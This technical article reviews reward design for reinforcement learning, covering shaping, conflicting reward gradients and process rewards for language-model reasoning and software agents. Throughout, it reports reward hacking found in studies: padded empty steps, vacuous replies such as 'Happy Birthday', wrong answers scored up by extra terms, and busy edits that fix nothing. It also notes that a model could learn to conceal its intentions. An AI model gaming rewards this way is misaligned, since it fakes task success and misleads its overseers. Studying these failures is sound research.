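Shaping helped most when the task had clear intermediate steps, such as picking up a key, which fits the results from Pac-Man and the mazes. On LavaGap and FourRooms, where the task is mostly to find a route, agents did best without shaping.

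Part of the gain after repair comes from the list of common mistakes in the repair instructions, not just from diagnosing each reward's faults. When the model was given only the training results, success was 68.6% on DoorKey and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. With the list but no warnings about the particular reward's faults, it was 87.6% and 70.7%.

In a stricter test, three language models received the list and a full description of the interface before their first attempt. Repair raised the average success rate in five of six comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. For example, Claude Opus 5's success rate on KeyCorridor rose from 84.2% to 99.9%. Clear instructions at the start therefore seem to provide much of the benefit.

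The warnings could also do harm. Simulated running tasks have no fixed definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and warned about reward hacking in every round. In response, the model removed useful parts of the reward. The researchers replaced this check with one based on whether the return was rising or falling. This stopped the false warnings but did not clearly improve the results.

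### Two functions and two curves

Knox recommends writing the task reward first and putting any shaping in a separate function. The agent can still train on the sum, but the designer plots both the task return and the shaped return during training. For the agent that walked in circles, the shaped return would rise while the task return stayed near zero. Booth and colleagues also advise defining the reward twice, once to specify the problem and once to help the algorithm learn.

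Keeping the functions separate also lets the designer use different discount factors. Many driving programs act ten times a second, and with γ = 0.99, a reward 23 seconds away counts for a tenth of its value. This discounting may help the algorithm learn, but few people would care so much less about a collision because it happens 23 seconds later. The designer can leave the discount out of the task return, which also makes the return easier to interpret. If the task reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the average return is the success rate.

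An agent may learn to collect the early rewards some time before it learns to finish, so a gap between the curves does not prove that the optimum has changed. To check, the designer can correct the mistake in a failed run and compare the shaped returns of the original and corrected versions. If the original scores higher, the reward is probably at fault. The curves can also rise together but level off below what the agent could have achieved without shaping, which the designer would discover only by training another agent without it.

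Recording a second return takes almost no computing time, but the designer has to write a task reward that measures what people want, which is much harder for driving than for a grid with a goal. Even progress is difficult to define. If the reward is the fraction of the route completed, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second.

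The designer also has to weigh progress against collisions, fuel, comfort and the law. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing all of these in money, as government agencies already do for some risks. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. The designer would also have to put a price on a late arrival or a frightened passenger.

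## Many reward terms in one sum: conflicting gradients in robots and language models

The reward for a walking robot can have ten or more terms, each with its own gradient. Two gradients conflict if the angle between them is more than 90°, which means their dot product is negative.

Suppose a policy has only two adjustable numbers. The gradient is (1, 0) for the first reward term and (−0.8, 0.6) for the second. Both gradients have length 1, and the angle between them is about 143°. The update follows their sum, (0.2, 0.6). The dot product of the update with a term's gradient gives the rate at which that term improves. This rate is 0.2 for each term, compared with 1 if it were the only term, so the conflict slows both terms but makes neither worse.

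Whether an update hurts one of the terms depends on their weights as well as the angle between their gradients. If the designer triples the weight of the second term, its gradient becomes (−2.4, 1.8) and the sum becomes (−1.4, 1.8). Each update now lowers the first term, even though the total reward rises.

### Removing the conflicting part

One response is to alter the gradients before adding them. Projection subtracts from one gradient the part that points against the other:

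g₂ − (g₂ · g₁ / |g₁|²) g₁

With the original weights, this changes the second gradient to (0, 0.6). If the first term has priority and keeps its gradient, the update is (1, 0.6). The first term then improves at its full rate of 1, but the second, which was improving before the projection, gets worse at a rate of 0.44.

A method called PCGrad treats the terms equally and removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. This gives (0.36, 0.48) and (0, 0.6), which sum to (0.36, 1.08). That is 1.8 times the original sum, so the step is longer but its direction is the same. This always happens with two conflicting gradients of equal length. PCGrad makes more difference when one gradient is much longer. With the second weight tripled, the update becomes (0.36, 2.28), and the first term improves at a rate of 0.36 instead of worsening at 1.4.

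After projection, the agent no longer follows the gradient of the reward that the designer wrote. The agent in the first section, which earned 1 for arriving and lost 0.1 for moving, would learn nothing with PCGrad because PCGrad would cancel both of its gradients completely. Giving priority to arrival would lead the agent to the goal, but it would also do so if the agent lost 1.2 for moving, even though staying put would then earn more.

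### When gradients should conflict

When reward terms trade off against each other, their gradients normally oppose each other at the best policy. If a robot earns v for its speed and loses v²/4 for the energy it uses, its best speed is 2. At that speed, the gradient is +1 for the speed term and −1 for the energy term. If they did not cancel, the robot could still raise its total reward by changing speed. Gradients that point in opposite directions late in training may therefore just mean that the policy has finished learning.

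The same cancellation does harm if one of the terms was only meant as a guide. Jeon's simulated humanoid was rewarded for keeping its torso upright, although a running body naturally leans. With a large weight on that term, training settles where the reward gained by running slightly faster equals the reward lost by leaning slightly more, a trade-off nobody wanted. A potential-based version of the term could not have opposed the speed reward, because its exact gradient would have been zero. The angle between the gradients is 180° in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish harmful conflicts from harmless ones, and the designer has to specify which terms matter for their own sake.

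### Separating the terms in robot training

*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2025) builds that judgement into PPO with a method called GCR-PPO. The designer sorts the reward terms into two groups. Task terms measure things like following a commanded speed or getting close to a goal. Regularisers, such as penalties for high joint forces, keep the movement realistic. When a task term and a regulariser conflict, the method projects the regulariser's gradient and leaves the task gradient unchanged. When terms in the same group conflict, it treats them equally, as PCGrad does.

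Computing a separate gradient for each term requires an estimate of how much each action helped or hurt that term. Ordinary PPO learns one value function for the total reward. GCR-PPO instead uses a value network with one output per term, and compares each output's prediction with what happened. It then scales all the terms by one common factor, which preserves the designer's relative weights.

Munn and colleagues compared GCR-PPO with ordinary PPO on 13 tasks in IsaacLab, a robot simulator, with ten training runs per method and task. They kept the default settings but tuned the amount of exploration separately for each method. GCR-PPO had the higher average return on 10 of the 13 tasks. The table shows some of the results, with each change given as a percentage of the average of the two returns.

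| Task | Conflicting pairs of terms | PPO | GCR-PPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Franka arm reaching a target | 0.20 | 0.749 | 0.743 | −0.8% |
| Shadow hand turning a cube | 0.39 | 9,453 | 9,231 | −2.4% |
| Go2 quadruped on rough ground | 0.45 | 36.8 | 36.3 | −1.4% |
| Humanoid running | 3.13 | 277 | 330 | +17.5% |
| Allegro hand turning a cube | 4.55 | 168 | 175 | +4.1% |
| Digit walking and handling objects | 30.71 | 23.5 | 33.1 | +34.0% |

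Munn and colleagues report an average gain of 4.6% across 13 tasks, but most of it came from the Humanoid and Digit tasks. The other 11 tasks gained about 0.6% on average. All three losses were on tasks with little conflict to remove, and only the Go2 loss was statistically significant. Overall, gains tended to be larger on tasks where more pairs of reward terms conflicted.

Ordinary PPO follows an estimate of the total reward's gradient. A method that discards part of that gradient still ended with a higher total reward, which is surprising and suggests that PPO was getting stuck in local optima, or learning too slowly, on the tasks with the most conflict.

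Munn and colleagues thought the IsaacLab rewards favored PPO because their designers had tuned them for it. So they added style bonuses, such as rewards for taking long strides or keeping the hips low, to two other humanoid tasks. On running, with up to four extra terms, GCR-PPO beat PPO for every combination they tried, by an average of 80%. PPO often settled on a policy that earned one bonus and neglected the rest. On throwing, with up to six extra terms, the average gain was only 2.6%. The terms in some combinations were impossible to satisfy together, and changing how the gradients are handled can't fix that.

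They also tested parts of the method separately. With one value output per term but no projection, the gain on IsaacLab was 2.1%, so nearly half of the full method's 4.6% gain may have come from better value estimates. Projection without priorities gained 4.8% there, so the priorities made no real difference on the standard tasks. But with the added bonuses, removing the priorities cut the gain on running from 80% to 31% and turned the small gain on throwing into a 65% loss.

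The projection made training up to 54% slower, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of terms (ten terms make 45 pairs). Results also varied more between runs. On the Digit task, the standard deviation across runs was 11.4 with GCR-PPO and 3.8 with PPO.

### What GRPO loses when it adds rewards

In language model training, the terms usually merge before there are any gradients to compare. GRPO first adds up the rewards for each answer. As before, it then subtracts the group's average from the total and divides by the group's standard deviation to get a score. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, point out that this can erase differences between rewards. Suppose one reward gives 1 for a correct answer and another gives 1 for a short one, and the group has two answers. If their totals are 0 and 1, their scores are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the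 scores are the same, although the better answer is now both correct and short. (An earlier example had scores of −1 and 1 because it used a slightly different formula for the standard deviation.)

The division can also magnify trivial differences, as it did with the tiny length penalty in that example. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) notes that this is a particular risk when rewards tend to move in opposite directions, because their sum then varies little.

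Without the division, the first two cases would get different scores, ±0.5 and ±1. A correct long answer and a wrong short one would still get the same score, since both have a total of 1. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for rewards that can take any value, GRPO cannot distinguish two mixtures of rewards with the same total once the rewards have been added.

GDPO, the remedy Liu and colleagues propose, computes a separate score for each reward, adds the scores, and then rescales the sums across the whole training batch. Before the rescaling, two answers with totals of 0 and 1 get scores of ±0.71 because they differ on one reward, while totals of 0 and 2 give ±1.41 because the answers differ on both.

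GDPO also gives more credit for rarer successes. Suppose that 1 of 16 answers is correct but long, and 8 of the wrong ones are short. GRPO gives the correct answer and the short wrong ones the same score. With GDPO, the correct answer gets 3.75 for correctness and −0.97 for length, or 2.78 in total, while a short wrong answer gets −0.25 + 0.97 = 0.72.

With two equally weighted rewards, GDPO provides no signal when every answer has the same total, because its scores for the two rewards cancel. Liu and colleagues suggest that it still provides one, and give an example in which three answers earn 1, 1 and 0 for one reward and 0, 0 and 1 for the other. But with equal weights, the scores in that example are 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second, which add up to zero for each answer.

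### GDPO's results

Liu and colleagues first trained small language models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. They ran each method five times. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO reached an average accuracy of 32.8% and put 80.7% of outputs in the right format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were smaller, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for format. GRPO without the division was almost as accurate as ordinary GRPO, but none of its outputs had the right format.

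They then trained three models on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for using at most 4,000 tokens. They tested each model on five benchmarks. GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of the 15 comparisons, less accurate in four and equal in one. It also produced fewer overlong answers in all 15. They report only one result for each model and method here, so the smaller differences in accuracy are weak evidence.

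The two rewards conflicted early in training. One model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 steps while its accuracy fell. Halving the weight of the length reward barely changed how often models exceeded the limit. Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only to correct answers. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME competition problems.

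| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length reward for any answer | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length reward for any answer | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward for correct answers only | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward for correct answers only | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the original length reward, both GRPO and GDPO made the model less accurate than it was before training. Changing the reward helped GRPO about as much as switching to GDPO did, but it also led to many more long answers. Only GDPO with the changed reward was more accurate than the untrained model.

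Separate normalisation has worked with other kinds of reward too. Ye and colleagues got better results with it than with GRPO when they trained models to describe images, with rewards for accuracy, completeness and good writing. In *Arena-T2I Hard*, Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator to follow prompts faithfully and to make attractive pictures. Training on attractiveness alone lowered faithfulness by 1.1%, while training on faithfulness alone raised faithfulness by 6.8% but lowered attractiveness by 2.5%. Training on both with GDPO raised faithfulness by 10.5% and attractiveness by 3.5%, so two rewards that conflict when used separately can still help each other when combined.

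*CorrGRPO* (2026), one of the corrections that *GDPO* has prompted, adjusts for correlations between rewards. But when it is added to GDPO's final step, it only multiplies the batch's reward gradient by a single number, which changes the gradient's length but not its direction.

### A search agent with five reward terms

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a long attempt to train a 4-billion-parameter language model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. A reward for exactly correct answers stopped producing gains after about 2,000 steps. Verma then tried F1, which gives an answer between 0 and 1 for how much it overlaps with the right one, and four extra terms:

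- a reward for answers supported by the retrieved text
- a penalty for each search
- a penalty for repeating similar searches
- a penalty for malformed commands

The table shows how the main designs fared.

| Reward | Runs reported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| F1 alone | 1 | Searched excessively and collapsed; stopped at about step 600 |
| Sum of all five terms | 2 | Accuracy fell as reward rose; collapsed at step 1,302, and at step 1,416 with a higher length limit |
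| Extra terms gated on F1 | 1 | Kept learning and gave the best results |
| Each term normalised separately | 4 | None beat the gated reward |

F1 alone failed partly because it didn't penalize extra searches. Verma also thinks that using several different terms protects against collapse. If every answer in a group has the same F1, that score gives GRPO no learning signal, but the answers may still differ in how many searches they used. Adding terms can therefore help training continue, although it can also cause conflicts.

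The sum of five terms had a different fault. A wrong answer could still earn the extra rewards. At step 500, the agent answered 26.8% of test questions exactly right. By step 1,000, its training reward had risen to about 0.50, but its accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. The text it had found appeared to support about 88% of its answers. A correct answer with a tidy search would have earned more, so the policy with the highest reward may still have been the intended one. But on questions the agent could not answer, the extra terms were probably the easiest way to raise the reward.

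### Gating on correctness

Verma's solution was to multiply the extra terms by a gate that depends on F1:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × extra terms

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 at F1 = 0 to 0.73 at F1 = 1. The gate is therefore 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer.

Suppose a wrong answer earns 0.6 from the extra terms, while a perfect answer earns 1 but loses 0.5 for a messy search. A plain sum scores the wrong answer higher, at 0.6 to 0.5. With the gate, the wrong answer earns 0 and the perfect answer earns about 0.63. Lowering the weights would also correct this example, but the extra terms could still reward wrong answers.

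When an answer is wrong, the gate cancels penalties as well as rewards, so extra searches don't lower the reward of an agent that is going to be wrong anyway. The designer also needs to watch the total penalty on a perfect answer, because if it exceeds about 1.37, that answer earns less than a completely wrong one.

Both the gate and Clip-Cov helped the final design work. Clip-Cov is a rule that blocks updates to the few tokens that are narrowing the model's choices fastest. When Verma removed only the gate, the agent kept training but did worse. When Verma removed only Clip-Cov, the agent's accuracy became erratic. So the gate seems to have improved what the agent learned, while Clip-Cov did more to keep training stable.

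Verma began testing the extra terms by removing one at a time, but the runs don't show which terms matter. The run without the reward for supported answers ran out of memory at about step 618, Verma paused the run without the search penalty at about step 250, and the run without the repetition penalty had not yet started.

### Why separate normalisation failed here

Verma also tried scoring each of the five terms separately within a group, and calls this Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization (GDPO). It is a separate design from the GDPO that Liu and colleagues published, though both methods normalise each reward before adding the rewards together.

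That step can remove a difference that the designer wanted. Suppose a model gives two answers, a right one with a search penalty of 0.02 and a wrong one with a penalty of 0.01. Their totals are 0.98 and −0.01, so GRPO favours the right answer. If the two reward terms are normalised separately, the right answer scores 0.71 for correctness and −0.71 for its searches. These cancel, so the model learns nothing from getting the question right. A larger weight on correctness would prevent this, but only if the designer applied it after normalisation.

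Verma similarly argues that F1, support and search cost tend to move together in this task, so scoring them separately produces gradients that partly cancel and weakens the signal for correctness. But the four runs are weak evidence for this explanation, because each used a different version of the method. The second was unstable or crashed, the third ran out of memory at about step 213, and the fourth had learned nothing by about step 250. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) uses the method of Liu and colleagues to train another search agent, so search itself may not be the problem.

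The other comparisons also rest on single runs. Given how much results varied between runs, Verma calculates that establishing a difference of 5 percentage points takes about 16 runs of each design. The measurements are also uncertain, since two evaluations of the gated agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average accuracies of 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma has not found out why. That gap is larger than the drop in accuracy that exposed the hacked reward. Verma still considers the gated agent the best of its family because it came first in both evaluations.

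Liu and colleagues found the same benefit as Verma when they gave the length reward only to correct answers, which strengthens the case for gating. Their best result on AIME combined gating with separate normalisation, so a designer can use both. Both versions of gating need the model to succeed some of the time. If nearly every answer is wrong, the extra terms rarely apply and teach the model almost nothing, which is one reason designers also try rewarding individual steps of reasoning.

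## Language models rewarded for each step of their work

A language model rewarded only for a correct final answer learns almost nothing from problems it nearly always gets wrong. Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a problem, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of being right. About 96% of the time all eight are wrong, and the model learns nothing from the group. When one answer is right, GRPO gives every token in it the same credit, including any detours. Likewise, when an answer first goes wrong at its ninth step, GRPO penalizes the eight good steps before it just as much as the mistake.

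A process reward model can help with both problems because it scores each step of a solution. The score can indicate whether the step itself is correct or estimate how likely the solution is to succeed from there. People can label steps by hand to train such a model, but this is expensive. Many designers instead have a language model finish the solution several times from each step and count how often it gets the right answer.

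*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reviews comparisons between reward models that score each step and those that score only whole answers. Step scores were often better for choosing the best of several finished answers, but their advantage in training was less clear. One likely reason is that training keeps changing the language model, so it can drift towards whatever the reward model overrates.

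### Empty steps that earned points

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They used PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned a "success reward" of 5. In some runs, a process reward model also gave each step a score of up to 1.

The model solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems before training and 30.6% after training on the success reward alone. With step scores added, it solved only 11.2% after one pass through the training data, and it got worse after that.

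The model had learned to write long lists of steps that did nothing. For a question about the tenth term of a sequence, one solution began with "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97. Later steps were just a single word or an emoji and still scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The solution had a return of 146.42, so it must have had more than 140 steps.

The best policy for this reward would take as many empty steps as possible and still end with a correct answer. But the reward of 5 for a correct answer is only about 3% of a return of 146, so training only weakly favored preserving the model's ability to solve problems.

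The way Gao and colleagues labelled steps may explain why empty ones scored so well. They counted a step as correct if a larger model could reach the right answer from there in at least one of eight attempts. An empty step hardly changes the larger model's chance of success, so it usually gets the same label as the step before it. Wrong steps are often labelled correct too. If the larger model recovers from a mistake in 20% of attempts, there is an 83% chance that at least one of eight attempts will succeed.

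Adding a score for the whole answer from a second learned model left accuracy at 30.6%, probably because that model only estimates what the answer checker already determines.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues tested two repairs. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and removes anything above zero:

reward = min(score − η, 0)

With η = 0.9, a score of 0.98 becomes 0 and a score of 0.2 becomes −0.7. Extra steps can no longer raise the return, but they can lower it, so the success reward has to be large enough to outweigh the penalties from writing out a solution.

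Delta uses the difference between neighbouring scores. If a solution has K steps with scores r₁ to r_K, the rewards are:

- r_k − r_{k+1} for each step before the last two
- r_{K−1} for the second-to-last step
- 0 for the last step, which has the success reward to guide it

Everything except the first score cancels:

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (r_{K−2} − r_{K−1}) + r_{K−1} = r₁

For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7 become rewards of 0.4, −0.3, 0.8 and 0, which add up to 0.9. The step rewards can therefore add at most 1 to a solution's return, however long the solution is.

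Delta resembles potential-based shaping with the sign reversed. If the score were the potential and there were no discount, potential-based shaping would give step k + 1 a reward of r_{k+1} − r_k, which is positive when the score rises. Delta instead gives step k the negative of that amount, r_k − r_{k+1}, so the reward is positive when the score falls.

Rewarding a fall in score works because PPO credits each step with the sum of all rewards from that step onwards. Under Delta, that sum equals r_k, the step's own score. In the example, the second step gets −0.3 + 0.8 = 0.5. Each step therefore gets credit only for its own quality, which removes the incentive to add more steps.

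With the safe formula and a final potential of zero, the rewards from step k onwards would add up to −r_{k−1}, which acts only as a baseline and leaves the exact gradient unchanged. Delta changes the gradient by adding a term that favours high-scoring steps. It limits how much a model can gain from a bad scorer, but it may change the best policy, which the theorem rules out for the safe formula.

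The table shows accuracy on MATH when the model always picks its most likely next token and when it samples at random.

| Training reward | Most likely tokens | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 16.8% |
| Success only | 30.6% | 27.1% |
| Success and step scores, after 1 pass | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Success and normalised step scores, after 5 passes | 12.4% | 12.8% |
| Success and Clip | 30.3% | 28.4% |
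| Success and Delta | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| Success, Clip and Delta | 31.4% | 28.2% |

Both repairs prevented the collapse, but they worked only slightly better than the success reward alone. Across six models, adding Clip and Delta together raised MATH accuracy by an average of 0.4 percentage points when the models always chose the most likely token and 1.2 points when they sampled tokens randomly. The gain with sampling is more convincing because all six models improved.

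Combining Clip and Delta may work best because Delta alone leaves a small incentive to keep writing. A step receives its own score only if another step follows it, and that score can be up to a fifth of the reward for a correct answer. Clip removes this incentive by making every score zero or negative.

### Judging a solution by its worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) blame the collapse on adding up the scores. Their method, PURE, rates a solution by its worst step, since one mistake can ruin an otherwise good proof. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the lowest score as its credit, and later steps get zero. The table compares summation with PURE on an invented solution, without discounting.

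| Step | Score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the worst step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans an approach | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.6 |
| Restates the problem | 0.8 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Makes an algebra mistake | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| Simplifies the result | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Rewarding the sum of the step scores teaches the model to plan and restate more often, even though this solution failed. Using only the worst step's score instead teaches it to avoid the whole route to the mistake, and adding more good steps can't raise that score.

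In practice, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight proportional to e^(−score/T), with T set to 0.1. This puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score, and the rest of the training program can add up the weighted scores as usual.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks before training. Training it on summed scores collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 its average had fallen to about 30%. With PURE and no checked answers, the best saved version averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on checked answers alone. On one benchmark, models trained with PURE's step scores needed about 30% as many training steps to reach the same accuracy.

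The researchers observed three kinds of reward hacking. In one, when the scores for each step were summed, the model learned to plan without solving anything, because planning steps scored well and attempts at a solution often contained mistakes. In another, a baseline penalised answers with more steps, so the model wrote its whole answer as one very long step.

In the remaining kind of reward hacking, the model replied "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or wrote nothing. The process reward model scores each step without using later ones, so it gave these harmless openings high scores even though no solution followed. This happened in every experiment that used PURE with step scores alone. In one run it began at training step 270, so judging a response by its worst step had delayed hacking but not prevented it.

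Checking the final answers to 800 of the 8,000 training problems kept training stable and raised average accuracy across five benchmarks to 53.3%. Most of the gain over using checked answers alone came from one small benchmark, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The average gain on the other four was only 0.6 points. Two other models also did better with the mixture of rewards, by 3.8 and 2.7 points, so the mixture probably helps, but by less than the overall average suggests.

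Training can also fail when a checker verifies the answers. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, another model began to produce long, repetitive answers that the checker still marked as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

Penalising a model's written reasoning also risks teaching the model to conceal its intentions, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*.

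### Paying for a better chance of success

Designers can also measure progress without a learned scorer. Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPE*, divide each solution into segments, eight in their preferred setting. At each boundary, they make the model give a final answer almost immediately, several times over. The share of correct answers is the potential Φ. Each segment then gets the credit

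outcome + 0.3 × [γΦ(after) − Φ(before)]

where the outcome is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The factor γ depends on the segment's length, falling from almost 1 for a very short segment to 0.9 for a long one.

Suppose a segment raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.2 to 0.5. The bracketed term is nearly 0.3 if the segment is very short and 0.25 if it is long. For a long segment with the same gain, but from 0.6 to 0.9, the term is only 0.21, and for a long segment that leaves the chance at 0.8, it is −0.08. The length penalty is therefore largest when the model could already answer, which is when more reasoning is least useful.

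This formula resembles potential-based shaping but lacks its guarantee for two reasons. Because γ changes, cancelling the potentials leaves a length penalty, which Ai and colleagues intended. Each segment also gets credit only for its own change in potential, without the later changes that would have cancelled it.

That second departure lets the potential guide individual steps. If Φ were the model's true chance of eventually succeeding, and γ were 1, the change in Φ over each segment would measure what that segment contributed. On average, rewarding this change would push the model in the same direction as the success reward, with less noise. But Φ measures the chance of success if the model has to answer at once, so it may undervalue preparation that helps only later.

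Across three models, SHAPE averaged 2.6 to 3.8 points higher accuracy than GRPO, with answers 23% to 32% shorter. The length penalty had to be carefully limited, because when Ai and colleagues let γ fall to 0.7, answers to competition problems shortened by about another quarter but performance collapsed. They think the model was stopping early to avoid the penalty, much like the models that give up when length is penalized.

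They also criticise MRT, an earlier method that credits each segment with the final outcome minus the potential before the segment. They argue that a model could gain reward by weakening its position and then recovering, and they found that potentials fell more often late in MRT training. However, the potential before a segment should act only as a baseline, so the falls may have had another cause.

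### A software agent rewarded for looking busy

Verma, who trained the search agent in the previous section, faced a harder version of the problem with an agent that repairs software. The agent was a 14-billion-parameter language model, and its tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in software projects. It had about ten turns per attempt to run commands and edit files, and it earned a reward only if the project's tests passed.

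Almost every attempt failed. Within 30 training steps, the agent's choices became nearly deterministic and its outputs shrank to about four tokens. Verma then trained five more versions, each with a slightly different setup. Clip-Cov and a penalty for drifting from the original model kept the second version running, but the later versions still succeeded too rarely to learn.

The fourth version added points for things like running commands, producing output and changing code. Failed attempts now earned different rewards from one another, so GRPO had a gradient again.

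That gradient pushed the agent towards activity. Suppose one failed attempt earns 0.25 for making many edits and another earns 0.05 for giving up. Because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, in a group of these two it reinforces the busy failure as strongly as it would a real repair. A repair would presumably still have earned the most, so the points had probably created a local optimum without changing which policy was best.

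The final version stayed stable for 146 steps, but the agent fixed essentially no more bugs than before, and only about 5% of its attempts passed any test. Verma describes an agent that made more edits and ran more tests without solving anything. But its average reward fell from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 at the end, so it doesn't seem to have become much better at earning reward either.

The misdirected points may not have been the main obstacle. Training used only about 280 tasks, and Verma thinks the model was too weak to repair whole projects often enough for this kind of training to work. None of the six versions rewarded partial repairs, a test that would have helped separate these explanations.

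Gating the extra points on a successful repair would have brought back the original problem, because the agent so rarely succeeded. Verma therefore recommends treating different rewards differently:

- Penalties for invalid commands, unsafe actions and repetition always apply.
- Points for progress apply only when a program confirms it, for example by checking that a form contains the right values instead of counting clicks.
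- Bonuses for efficiency apply only after success or confirmed progress.

### Paying for tests that start to pass

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MILE*, built a reward for software agents out of confirmed progress. After each change to the code, a second copy of the project runs the tests in the background, which adds about two seconds of waiting on average. For bug repairs, the potential is

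0.05 × (share of relevant files seen) + 0.2 × (share of failing tests fixed − penalty for breaking others)

The penalty is 0.1 plus half the share of working tests that the agent has broken. The agent earns the change in this potential at each step.

If two files are relevant, opening one earns 0.025 and opening it again earns nothing. Fixing half of the failing tests earns 0.1. Breaking a tenth of the working tests subtracts 0.03, and repairing them only restores that 0.03. An agent therefore earns nothing from running commands unless it finds a relevant file or changes which tests pass.

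When the agent writes a whole program from scratch, it earns 0.1 for each additional passing test. To keep updates small, Cui and colleagues count at most six lost tests or three gained tests per step. This limit has the same weakness as the clipping in the earlier ring example. An agent that breaks ten tests in one edit loses 0.6, then earns 1.0 if it repairs them over four edits.

The agent is still unlikely to learn this trick, because each step gets its own reward plus only a fifth of the later rewards, which are also discounted. The edit that broke the tests would get a score of about −0.44.

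Cui and colleagues report substantial improvements in repairing bugs and writing whole programs. Their method depends on tests that measure partial success and, for repairs, on a list of the relevant files, which usually comes from a known solution. Training tasks like SWE-bench provide the tests and the file list, but most other work does not.

### When step rewards help agents

Step rewards should help most on long tasks, where it is hard to tell from the final outcome how much any one action helped. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested this by training a 9-billion-parameter model to edit film trailers. The four kinds of task were choosing shots, ordering them, trimming them, and adding sound and transitions. A separate language model scored each turn, and the model being trained also received a score for its finished work.

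Trained on the final score alone, the agent improved its average result from 0.284 to 0.413. Adding step scores at a constant weight made it worse on three of the four tasks. The step scores at first encouraged the agent to inspect the footage and use its tools properly. Later it reasoned at excessive length and repeated tool calls, and its step scores kept rising while it finished fewer tasks.

Zhao and colleagues then kept the step scores for the first 20 of 50 training updates and reduced their weight to zero over the next ten. The average result rose to 0.447. Most of the gain came from tasks that involved adding sound and transitions, where the agent took more than 60 turns and its result rose from 0.201 to 0.293. On the other tasks, which took 30 to 40 turns, step scores made little difference or were slightly harmful. Only 26 test tasks involved sound and transitions, so the size of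 the gain is uncertain.

The fading step scores played the same part as the ANYmal robot's temporary reward for moving towards its target.

Step rewards can also measure progress before an agent first succeeds. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) follows an agent on one difficult programming task during training. The original model and the first two saved versions all failed, so the outcome reward was the same for all three. But the share of stages completed correctly rose from two of eight to four of seven and then five of six, and the next version solved the task. This is a single, selected example of the kind of difference that an outcome reward misses.

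Working out which actions deserve credit is harder. One approach compares different actions an agent took from the same state in separate attempts. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) found that this improved individual decisions in FrozenLake, a small grid game where the same states recur. In a programming task, where two attempts rarely reach the same state, the trained model's decisions were not consistently better than the original model's.

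Even when two attempts share a state, a good result may depend more on what happened afterwards than on the action being judged. In *AdaStep*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) scale down the step credit roughly in proportion to the share of the variation in returns that comes from the action itself. If the action accounts for a tenth of the variation, it keeps roughly a tenth of the credit. They report consistent improvements with three language models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments.

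*RLVP* (2026) adds that even a good measure of progress helps only if the agent can make the progress being rewarded and the training method limits the size of each update. Verma's agent would probably have struggled to meet the first condition whatever it earned points for, because when only one attempt in 20 passes any test, a reward for each repaired test is nearly as sparse as a reward for the whole repair.
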